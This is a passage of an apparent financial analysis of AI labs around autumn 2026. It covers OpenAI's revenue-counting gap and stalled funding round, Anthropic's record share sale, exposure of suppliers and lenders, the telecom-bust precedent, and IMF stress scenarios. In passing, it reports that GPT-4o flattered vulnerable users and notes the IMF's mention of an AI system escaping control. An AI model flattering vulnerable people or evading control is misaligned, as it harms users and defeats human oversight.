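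In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbid emotional companion chatbots from obstructing users who want to leave. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they protect children. The inquiry addresses the business model directly, but ordering companies to provide information does not change what they may do.

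### Failure while money was plentiful

Both companies failed while investors were still funding AI. Inflection gave up frontier training nine months after raising $1.3 billion, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in a year when OpenAI raised $122 billion. Investors and buyers were choosing which companies to give money to, and they were not persuaded by users who had long conversations but did not pay.

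The two cases are too few to show how often a richer company absorbs a struggling lab, and both depended on Microsoft and Google having billions to spend on a small number of researchers. In a general downturn, potential buyers might be cutting their own costs. Character.AI's two sales also suggest that timing matters a lot. In 2024 it still had the people Google wanted, and its investors more than doubled their money. By the time it looked for a buyer again, it had a popular app that lost money every month, and the highest bidder offered about what the company had spent on computing in the previous five months.

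## Investor doubts in autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was initially expected to be valued at up to $2 trillion. By early December Anthropic had completed the largest share sale in history, at a valuation below $2 trillion, while OpenAI was still trying to raise a smaller sum.

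### The missing $20 billion

In late September news outlets put OpenAI's revenue run rate at about $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that documents OpenAI had shared with its backers gave a figure close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. The gap came from a difference in how sales through partners were counted, not from a decline in OpenAI's business.

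Many businesses use a lab's models through a cloud provider, which bills the customer, keeps a cut and passes on the rest. Suppose the customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20. A lab that counts gross sales records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses, while a lab that counts net sales records $80 of revenue. If running the model costs another $50, both labs make a profit of $30. But the second lab looks a fifth smaller by revenue, and its profit margin is 37.5% instead of 30%.

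American accounting rules permit both methods, depending on the lab's role in the sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted by Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, says it matters who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic counts the full $100. OpenAI normally counts only its share of certain partner sales, but it had given investors a gross figure because they wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic.

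The gap is too large to be an ordinary sales commission. To account for a $20 billion difference, partners would have had to keep 29% of the sales they handled even if all $70 billion had come through them, and 57% if half had. A person who spoke to CNBC mentioned partnerships with companies like Nvidia, so the gross figure may have covered more than cloud sales.

The lower figure also fits OpenAI's later results better. OpenAI told investors that its run rate had grown 77% in the third quarter, which means it started the quarter at about $28 billion. Steady growth from $28 billion to $50 billion would bring in a little under $10 billion over three months, and OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was $10 billion.

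Share prices fell within hours of the report. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reports that shares fell 8% at CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI; 5.5% at Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI; and 5.3% at Intel. Super Micro, which makes servers, lost almost 5%, AMD and Broadcom each lost 4%, and Nvidia lost 2.9%. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August.

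The change in definition mattered because investors had been using the $70 billion figure to judge demand for AI, and many hadn't known that it included partners' money. Excluding that money, a valuation of $1.4 trillion would have been 28 times OpenAI's revenue instead of 20 times.

OpenAI tried to calm investors by setting a target of a $70 billion revenue run rate by the end of the year, as Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*. If OpenAI meant net revenue, it needed to grow 40% in three months. By the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion. OpenAI also forecast revenue of nearly $13 billion for the fourth quarter, less than the roughly $15 billion that steady growth to the target would bring in.

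### Anthropic's share sale

Some investors already preferred Anthropic in the summer. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July the price of resold Anthropic shares implied the company was worth $1.2 trillion, compared with $908 billion for OpenAI. However, almost nobody wanted to sell Anthropic shares, so a few trades set that price.

When Anthropic published its prospectus in late October, press reports suggested a value of up to $2 trillion. The company then set a much lower price range of $70 to $78 a share. Demand was strong enough for it to charge $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and to offer about 19% more shares than planned, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). (The $105 billion in that headline is in Singapore dollars.)

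Trading began on 19 November. The prices below come from Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026), Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026).

| Date | Price of one Anthropic share |
|---|---|
| 18 November | Sold to investors at $83 |
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, reached $115.10, closed at $97.17 |
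| 20 November | About $86 during the day |
| 24 November | Fell to $75.61, closed at $81.91 |
| 25 November | Fell to $73.85 |
| 3 December | Closed at a record $121.04 |

News reports calculated very different valuations from these prices. On 3 December, 第一财经's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) valued Anthropic at $1.57 trillion, with the shares at $119.90, while ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued it at nearly $2.2 trillion, with the shares at $122.14. The first valuation implies about 13 billion shares and the second about 18 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued.

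The $1.5 trillion valuation at the time of the sale also uses the larger count, by which Anthropic gained about $700 billion in two weeks. Comparing figures based on different counts can show falls that never happened. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, reports that Anthropic's market value dropped below $1 trillion on 24 November. That figure uses the smaller count. The share price was then 9% below the offer price, but comparing the figure with $1.5 trillion would suggest that investors had lost a third of their money. The Financial Times figure of $1.4 trillion in early December also seems to use the smaller count, so it does not mean that the company had lost value since listing.

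Anthropic's share price is also an unreliable guide to what investors think of AI. The public offering covered only about 6% of the company on the larger count, so relatively few buyers or sellers can move the price a lot. Investors traded about 2.3 billion shares in the first two weeks, twice as many as were sold in the offering, which suggests a lot of short-term trading. The recovery also had some causes unrelated to Anthropic's sales. 快科技 mentions the company's support for new American encryption standards, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) expects a further boost when Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100, because funds that track the index will have to buy its shares.

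### How much Anthropic raised

Reports of the sum raised range from $81.3 billion to $119.5 billion, depending on which parts they include. Anthropic (2026) gave the full account when it announced the final figures on 20 November.

| Part of the sale | Amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 980 million shares sold to the public | $81.3 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Private sale to seven technology companies | $26.0 billion | $107.3 billion |
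| 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy | $12.2 billion | $119.5 billion |

AsiaOne counts only the first part. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) and NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) also include the private sale. Almost $2 billion of the total went to existing shareholders because, NPR reports, the seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees.

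The sale raised twice what the company would have raised at the middle of its price range. If revenue stayed flat and the company paid for all the computing it has promised to buy, its money would last until about the end of 2030. Without the sale, the money would have run out in spring 2029.

### OpenAI's unfinished round

OpenAI cut its funding target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed limited interest, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported on 2 November that the company had raised less than half of the original $30 billion (cited in Tangermann, 2026, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*). It had secured about $11 billion, a little over half of the smaller target. A month later the round was still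 open, and OpenAI had given investors more time.

OpenAI does not need the $20 billion immediately. It had more than $100 billion at the end of September, and the new money would cover only about five months of cash burn at this year's rate. The lower valuation would also dilute existing owners only slightly more, since new investors would get 1.6% of the company for $20 billion instead of 1.4%.

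The price matters more as a guide to what OpenAI can expect when it goes public. According to Dina, two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless opinion of AI improves quickly. Even so, $1.25 trillion is 38% more than the value implied by resale prices in July. Investors are refusing to pay for another large rise, which shows less doubt than a collapse in price would.

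Kitson reports that some of OpenAI's backers were annoyed that the company presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them, and that some advisers said wealthy private clients had shown an unprecedented lack of interest. Critics also questioned OpenAI's non-binding spending commitments and its ambiguous annualised figures, a complaint that the October correction had made easy to understand. OpenAI responded that it was growing and that its number of business customers had doubled in the third quarter. The expected investors include SoftBank and the venture capital firm Sequoia.

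OpenAI has also moved its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027. It had submitted confidential paperwork in June, and many investors expected a listing in the autumn. In August, it put off the listing until 2027 at the earliest, and Friar, its finance chief, told employees it would be fine if Anthropic went first because "we are running our own race". Anthropic's share sale came three months later, so the dates don't support Kitson's claim that the sale caused the delay, though it may have made OpenAI's position harder.

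### How doubt reaches suppliers and lenders

Investors' doubts about a lab can affect companies that have never dealt with it, as OpenAI's agreement with Oracle shows. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. Oracle has to provide the data centres before it can collect most of that money, and it borrows to help pay for them. It sold $18 billion of bonds that September. Oracle's lenders therefore depend partly on OpenAI's payments, which OpenAI needs future customers and investors to fund.

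In an invented example, a supplier spends $10 billion on a data centre, borrowing $8 billion of it over five years at 6% interest. A lab promises to pay the supplier $2.4 billion a year. The supplier pays $1.9 billion a year on the loan and $0.3 billion a year to run the data centre, which leaves it $0.2 billion.

If the lab could pay only half of what it had promised, the supplier would be short by $1 billion a year and would have to find the money elsewhere or ask its lenders for easier terms.

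But the supplier can suffer even if the lab never misses a payment. If nervous lenders wanted 10% interest on the next loan of this kind, the payments would rise to $2.1 billion and leave the supplier with nothing. It would have to charge the lab more or stop building. The lab would then have less computing to sell, which would give investors a better reason to doubt it.

This helps explain why Oracle and CoreWeave lost more than Nvidia on 8 October. Nvidia gets paid when it delivers chips, while companies that rent out computing need customers to keep paying for years. Lenders also want to know whether a customer's promise is binding, so the critics' complaint about OpenAI's non-binding commitments matters well beyond OpenAI's own funding round.

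Suppliers are also exposed when they invest in their customers. The seven buyers in Anthropic's private share sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all supply chips, memory or computing to the AI industry. They paid $26 billion, more than a third of what Anthropic must pay for computing in the 12 months after September. Much of that money will probably return to some of them as revenue.

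These investments can make sense for a supplier, which keeps a good customer and shares in its growth. By 3 December, the seven companies had gained about $12 billion on paper. But if Anthropic's sales disappointed, they would lose orders and their Anthropic shares would fall in value at the same time. Broadcom is in the most complicated position because it has also promised to cover payments on a $63 billion chip deal if Anthropic can't make them. Broadcom's own share price fell 4% on 8 October because of news about a different lab.

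OpenAI has fewer ways to borrow for itself because the main credit agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, have not rated it. Dina reports that the lack of a rating makes its borrowing expensive. Many insurers and pension funds restrict how much they lend to companies without a good rating, so fewer lenders compete for OpenAI's business. OpenAI avoids some of this expense when its partners borrow to build data centres for it.

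### What OpenAI has cut or postponed

Several of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 look like attempts to save money or computing, but the evidence for a shortage is mixed.

The largest was the February cut to its compute plans, from about $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion, to be spent over a shorter period. By July the plans had risen to about $856 billion. That reversed about a third of the cut in total spending but nearly all of the cut in average yearly spending, though the figures may not cover the same things.

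OpenAI also limited how much subscribers could use. It kept Dots off the $20 plan until December, probably because of the cost of computing, since it widened access once cheaper models could do some of the work. The planned cut to allowances on the $200 plan is weaker evidence of pressure on computing. OpenAI cancelled that cut and raised other allowances, which a company with a severe shortage of computing could hardly have done.

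OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o probably had little to do with money, because serving the model's few remaining users would have been a very small part of ChatGPT's costs. The company may have saved more in staff time than in computing, and it had other reasons to retire a model that had flattered vulnerable users.

OpenAI's total spending kept growing despite these decisions. Its expected cash burn for the year is about 80% higher than it had forecast. So far, investors' doubts have delayed its fundraising and its listing but have not forced it to cut its overall spending.

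### Why the market was nervous

Some of the autumn's falls had causes outside the labs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the week before Anthropic's listing after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, expected the affair to bring closer scrutiny of whether AI companies had broken export laws. That would worry investors in any company that sells advanced chips abroad.

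Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and AI shares rallied that day. Anthropic's shares did not, and they fell below the offer price the next day, so the scandal cannot explain all of their decline.

Investors were also worried about the midterm elections. Tangermann writes that lawmakers who campaigned against data centres are set to take control of Congress early next year. If they delay construction, chipmakers could lose orders and labs could have less computing to sell. But a delay could be welcome to a lab that has ordered too much computing.

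AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) notes that the share sale succeeded despite investors' fears of a bubble and public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods. Shares in Google, Amazon and Intel had all fallen sharply by early November, when investors were questioning how much debt the industry had taken on.

### A bubble ending, or a choice between labs

In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its likely earnings justify, often because they expect to resell it for more. Those who think the AI bubble is ending can point to OpenAI's stalled funding round and the broad fall in share prices on 8 October. If investors had doubted only OpenAI, they would have had less reason to sell shares in companies with many other customers.

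But Anthropic's results do not fit well with the end of a bubble, because money for AI labs was still plentiful. In a single month, investors gave Anthropic nearly six times as much money as OpenAI was asking for, and two weeks later those investors' shares were worth 46% more than they had paid.

The simpler explanation is that investors had begun to compare the two companies' accounts. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, and Anthropic's was $567 million. OpenAI lost more in those three months than Anthropic had in its entire history. One investor in both told the Financial Times that the two companies "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

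OpenAI was asking for almost the same price per dollar of revenue as Anthropic, even though Anthropic was close to breaking even, and many investors refused. If both companies count partner sales in full, OpenAI's asking price of $1.25 trillion was about 18 times its run rate at the end of September, while Anthropic sold its shares at about 19 times its run rate at the end of October. By 3 December Anthropic's multiple had risen to about 27.

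Anthropic's listing may also have hurt OpenAI by giving investors somewhere else to put their money. Before November, investors had few ways to buy into a leading lab, and most of the shares they could buy were hard to sell. Investors can sell Anthropic's shares on any trading day, and some might choose them for that reason alone, even if they don't think OpenAI is overpriced.

On balance, the doubts of autumn 2026 look more like investors choosing between labs than the end of a bubble. Losses at OpenAI could still hurt Anthropic, because the two labs use many of the same suppliers. A supplier that lost money on OpenAI would have less to invest in Anthropic and might have to pay more to borrow.

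OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 will be a better test of investor confidence than its private round, because anyone will be able to buy or sell the shares. If OpenAI has to accept a much lower price while Anthropic and the suppliers hold their value, investors' doubts will be about OpenAI in particular. If all of them lose value together, the doubts will be about AI as a business.

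## How far prices could fall: the telecom bust of 2000 to 2002 and official scenarios for AI

The closest precedent for a loss of confidence in AI as a business is the telecom bust of 2000 to 2002. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to fill it within a few years. The traffic came later than planned and at much lower prices, and by then many of the companies were bankrupt.

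### Why companies laid too much fibre

A false estimate of internet traffic growth contributed heavily to the telecom bust. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998. At that rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold each year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it had grown that fast only briefly, in 1995 and 1996, and had since slowed to roughly doubling each year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by nearly 2,000, while doubling every year would multiply it by eight.

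Digging the trench accounts for most of the cost of a fibre route, so each company laid many more strands than it needed. Engineers were also learning to send dozens of colours of light down one strand, which let each strand carry far more data. Estimates from 2001 and 2002 suggest that about 3% to 5% of American long-distance fibre was in use. That exaggerates the waste, since some strands were meant as spares. But several companies had built networks between the same cities, and each had expected to win a large share of the traffic.

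Equipment makers kept the boom going by lending to their own customers. By September 2000 Lucent, a leading American manufacturer, had promised customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, about a quarter of its annual sales. Such a loan lets a manufacturer report a sale immediately, but the manufacturer is repaid only if the customer survives. Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to businesses, went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million, and Lucent lost both the loan and the customer.

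### The size of the fall

| | Fall | Period | Return to the old peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares | 78% | March 2000 to October 2002 | 2015 |
| S&P 500 index of large US companies | 49% | March 2000 to October 2002 | 2007 |
| Cisco shares | 89% | March 2000 to October 2002 | December 2025 |
| Lucent shares | 99% | December 1999 to October 2002 | Never |
| US telecom companies' yearly investment | About half | 2000 to 2003 | Not within 20 years |
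| US telecom employment | About 22% | 2001 to 2004 | Never |

Cisco, which made equipment for directing internet traffic, is the most instructive case for AI investors. It had large profits and little debt when its shares peaked, and it remained successful afterward. Even so, investors who bought at the peak waited 25 years for the share price to return to that level, without adjusting for dividends or inflation.

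Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. It listed assets of $22.4 billion, but a Singaporean company later paid $250 million for a 61.5% stake, which valued the company at about $400 million. WorldCom filed in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. It had hidden its decline by recording the fees it paid to use other companies' lines as long-term investment, and investigators found about $11 billion of false accounting.

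Michael Powell, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that month that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion of market value in two years, by some estimates. It also owed close to $1 trillion.

### Growing traffic did not save the companies

Internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year during the bust, but wholesale prices on some busy routes fell by about 90% within a few years. Owners of idle cable had already paid for it, so they were better off selling capacity at almost any price above the running cost than leaving it unused. If traffic doubles in a year while the price of carrying it falls by 60%, revenue falls by 20%. A company that borrowed expecting revenue to rise can therefore fail even if it forecast traffic correctly.

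Later companies benefited from these losses, but the investors who had paid for the cables received almost none of the benefit. Google was buying unused fibre by 2005, the year YouTube began, and Netflix started streaming films in 2007. Cheap undersea capacity also helped Indian companies sell software and telephone services to American customers.

### How AI compares

The AI build-out is much larger than the telecom one. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. That would average 3.6% of the country's annual output. American telecom companies invested about $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of output.

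**Profits and debt.** Most of the new fibre companies had no profits to invest, so they depended on lenders and shareholders. Much of the AI spending comes from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre networks. Hyperscalers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have very profitable older businesses, but those profits no longer cover all of their AI spending. In December 2025 the Bank of England reported that large technology companies were expected to raise about half of the money for their AI infrastructure from outside, mostly as debt, according to Newswav's *US tech valuations close to most stretched since dot com bubble*.

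Borrowing has grown quickly since then. Companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by 1 October, according to a Bank of England figure reported by Dina (2026) in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. Annual spending on AI equipment and buildings is approaching $1 trillion, so the debt equals somewhat more than half of nine months' spending, although companies may not spend the money in the year they borrow it.

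Hyperscalers alone will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England puts this at about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts hyperscalers' share of such bonds at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to Stan's *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (2026). The percentages probably differ because the Bank counts only bonds it links to AI.

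In 2001 most fibre-optic cable was unused, while in 2026 AI labs pay high prices for extra computing at short notice. This is the clearest difference between the two booms, but it is weaker evidence of lasting demand than it looks, because labs use much of their computing for research. Research took roughly half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025 and nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. If investors are funding that research and stop, the demand for computing it creates could disappear much faster than demand from customers.

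AI chips lose value much faster than fibre-optic cable. Fibre laid in 2000 was still useful twenty years later, and better equipment at each end increased what it could carry. Epoch AI estimates that new chips deliver 49% more computing per dollar each year. At that rate, computing that costs $1 today would cost about 30 cents in three years and 14 cents in five. Buildings and power connections last longer, but a company that bought idle chips cheaply after a crash would have only a few years to find a use for them. If companies stopped buying chips, much of the surplus would be obsolete within about five years, so it would depress prices for less time than surplus fibre did.

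A few companies have made most of the promises in AI, whereas Lucent and its rivals sold to many telephone and internet companies. The IMF examined 14 deals since 2023 in which investors, mainly hyperscalers, put money into financially weaker AI companies that then agreed to buy the investors' services or chips. In the IMF article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) count about $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt in these deals, and promised purchases worth $1.4 trillion. Stan adds that the companies receiving the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, and that a handful of them account for most of the financing and the promised revenue.

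This resembles Lucent's lending on a much larger scale. If the companies could honour only half of their promises and their shares halved in value, the investors would lose $700 billion of expected revenue and $150 billion on their shares at the same time, before any losses on the debt. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", and Anthropic's suppliers took it on when they bought its shares. Shares have one advantage over Lucent's loans, since a company doesn't default when its share price falls.

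### The case against the comparison

Optimists can argue that the telecom companies built for rumoured traffic that did not exist, while AI companies lack the capacity to serve customers who already pay. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, which is enough to explain why they want more computing. Most of the building is also being done by companies that could survive a large mistake. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at Moody's Ratings, says the big hyperscalers entered this cycle with plenty of cash, 凤凰网 reports.

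These are good reasons to expect fewer bankruptcies among the largest builders than in 2002. Shareholders have less protection, as Cisco's history shows, and so do weaker companies. Stan notes that neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI computing, have more debt and lower profits than hyperscalers, and that hyperscalers' free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) is falling fast.

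Strong demand may not prevent a fall in valuations, because use can grow while profits disappoint. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned in April that stronger competition could lower the profit margins investors expect from AI and cause an abrupt fall in markets, even if AI makes the economy more productive. Prices for a given level of AI performance are already falling by a factor of at least nine each year. So far, customers have responded by using much more AI and paying extra for better models. If both responses weakened while new data centres were still opening, AI companies would have to pay for new capacity while falling prices held down their revenue, as the owners of fibre did.

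The telecom precedent therefore fits neoclouds and labs better than Microsoft or Google. A fall of three-quarters or more is plausible for companies whose value depends almost entirely on future growth. Profits from their other businesses should limit the hyperscalers' losses, though Cisco's fall in the telecom bust is a reason not to rely too heavily on that.

### The IMF's scenarios

Official institutions mostly study what a fall in AI valuations would do to the wider economy. They use stress scenarios, in which they assume a shock and estimate the damage. A stress scenario is not a forecast, so an institution can publish a severe one without thinking a crash is likely.

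The IMF published a mild scenario in October 2025. It combined a moderate correction in AI share prices with tighter financial conditions, which make borrowing harder or more expensive for companies and households. World growth was 0.4 percentage points lower than in the IMF's main forecast. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), published in January, said the loss could be larger with a deeper fall in share prices, a sharp drop in technology investment, and smaller productivity gains than expected. The drop in investment would force workers and money to move to other industries, which takes time. The same article estimated that AI could instead raise world output by 0.3% in 2026 if its productivity benefits began to arrive.

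The October 2026 scenarios go further. In the worst of the three, AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn much less than investors hoped. Investors lose confidence, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. American companies invest less, which hurts the Asian countries that supply them. World growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be, 凤凰网 reports.

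At the world economy's present size, that is about $1.6 trillion of output. In its main forecast, the IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). If growth in 2028 would otherwise be roughly the same as in 2027, the bust would reduce it to about 2.1%. The main forecast already assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so this loss would come on top of some slowing.

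The other two scenarios are more hopeful. In one, AI raises productivity and brings strong growth with low inflation. In the other, AI works as promised but chipmakers cannot keep up with orders, so inflation and interest rates rise and growth suffers until supply improves. The IMF does not say which of the three is most likely. It adds that an AI system escaping control, or a devastating cyberattack using AI, could destroy investors' confidence.

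A single figure for world growth does not show which countries would lose most. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, largely because of demand for AI equipment, so a country like that could suffer far more than the average. The growth figure also gives little idea of what would happen inside the AI industry. The American recession of 2001 was mild and lasted eight months, but telecom investment halved and Lucent lost nearly all its market value.

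The 2001 slowdown was also larger than in the IMF's worst AI scenario. World growth fell from nearly 5% in 2000 to about 2.5% in 2001, although the September 11 attacks and other shocks contributed. An AI bust that coincided with another crisis could likewise reduce growth by more than the scenario's 1.3 percentage points.

### How the fall could spread

The IMF has become more worried about the financial system this year. In April it said the effect of slower AI investment on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it listed an AI correction, cyberattacks and rising government bond yields as shocks that could sharply tighten financial conditions.

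Investors' borrowing could spread a fall in share prices to other assets. If an investor buys $100 of shares, half of it with borrowed money, a 30% fall cuts the investor's own stake from $50 to $20. The lender may then demand more cash, and the investor may have to sell other shares or bonds to raise it, which lowers their prices too. Stan reports that hedge funds' share positions and loans to investors for buying shares have together reached about 15% of advanced economies' output.

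Banks could also cut lending. In the IMF's latest general stress test, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The test does not isolate the effect of an AI crash, but it suggests more banks would be in a weak position if one happened.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to Britain's financial system, has focused on these links. In July 2026 it warned that a fall in AI shares could cause a "sharp" correction across stock markets, particularly in the United States, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. In November the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, and said that trouble in one market was increasingly likely to spread to others.

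According to the same report, investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings since July, but the effects on other markets had been limited and the British financial system had coped. This is somewhat reassuring, but those were small tests compared with a long fall in which AI companies could not refinance their debts.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has tested larger falls in share prices without linking them to AI. In its 2025 test of large banks, it assumed a severe recession in which unemployment reached 10% and American share prices fell by 50%, about as much as the S&P 500 did from 2000 to 2002. All 22 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements despite losses of more than $550 billion. The result suggests that the biggest American banks could survive an AI crash of that size, but the test did not cover private lenders, neoclouds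 or labs.

Governments and central banks would probably have less room to help than they did in 2001. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during that year, and the US government had recently run a budget surplus. In 2026 government debts are high, and expensive oil is pushing up inflation, so cutting rates would be riskier. The Bank of England thinks the demand for money to build AI data centres may also be raising interest rates worldwide, and higher rates reduce what investors will pay for profits that are still years away.

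## What a sharp fall would do to labs: money, products, training and safety work

When a lab's valuation falls, it has to sell a larger part of itself to raise the same amount of money. If investors value a company at *V* before a share sale and pay *R* for new shares, they end up owning

*R* / (*V* + *R*)

of it. The table applies this to OpenAI, starting from the $1.25 trillion valuation it was still asking for in early December 2026. The first sum, $40 billion, is the cash it expects to burn in 2027. The second, $150 billion, is roughly what it would need by the end of 2030 under its July forecast, beyond the cash it already has.

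| Fall in valuation | Value before the sale | Share sold to raise $40 billion | Share sold to raise $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 trillion | 3% | 11% |
| 30% | $875 billion | 4% | 15% |
| 70% | $375 billion | 10% | 29% |
| 90% | $125 billion | 24% | 55% |

Even if its valuation fell 90%, OpenAI could fund next year's spending by selling about a quarter of the company. Its current owners would lose most of their money, but the company could survive the lower price alone. It would be in danger if investors and lenders stopped offering money on any terms while its computing bills still came due.

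### Staff paid in shares

OpenAI gave its staff shares worth about $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $10 billion a year. To keep paying them that much in shares, it would have to give them about 0.8% of the company a year at today's valuation, 2.8% after a 70% fall and 8% after a 90% fall.

A fall in a lab's valuation also cuts the pay of employees who receive shares. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year in cash and $700,000 in shares that the lab promised before the fall. A 70% fall cuts the shares to $210,000 and total pay by almost half. The lab can make up the difference in cash, which it may not have, or in more shares, which dilutes other shareholders. If it does neither, it may lose the engineer. The risk is greatest when only one lab's shares have fallen, because a rival can then offer shares that people still want. If every lab's shares fell together,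 the best offers would come from companies that can pay in cash, such as Google.

Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If the share price fell this winter, they would bear the full loss on those shares.

### Three scenarios

A fall of 70%, less severe than the Nasdaq's in the telecom bust, could happen without a panic. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) estimated that the company's $965 billion valuation depended on a gross margin of 40% to 50% and on revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If the margin fell below 35%, its estimate of the company's value dropped by 70% to 81%. Anthropic's third-quarter margin was about 42% by PitchBook's definition, which deducts all computing costs.

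The scenarios below start from the labs' finances in early December 2026. OpenAI should begin 2027 with about $86 billion, excluding its unfinished funding round. Anthropic has about $250 billion, counting its cash at the end of September and the proceeds of its share sale. Google pays for AI mostly out of profits from its other businesses. The third scenario assumes that customer spending falls 30% from the latest run rates and then stays flat. All the results are rough estimates.

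| Scenario | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A 30% fall, funding open | Sells 4% of itself instead of 3% to raise $40 billion | Has no need to raise money | Little change |
| 2. A 70% fall, funding scarce for a year | Ends 2027 with $46 billion, or $11 billion if revenue doubles instead of tripling | Uses about $21 billion in a year if revenue stays flat | Builds more slowly, but can take customers from weaker rivals |
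| 3. A 70% fall, customers spend 30% less | Runs out of cash in about nine months on planned spending | Runs out of cash around mid-2030 | Earns less, and may not collect all that Anthropic owes it |

### Scenario 1: a 30% fall with funding open

Anthropic's shares have already fallen this much before, dropping 36% from their first-day high within a week and then recovering. A 30% fall from their record close on 3 December would bring them back to about $85, slightly above the November offering price.

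Labs can still raise money during a moderate market fall. When Anthropic sold its shares, the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 13% since early October, yet investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). Weaker companies did less well, and several technology companies had recently withdrawn plans to list (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*).

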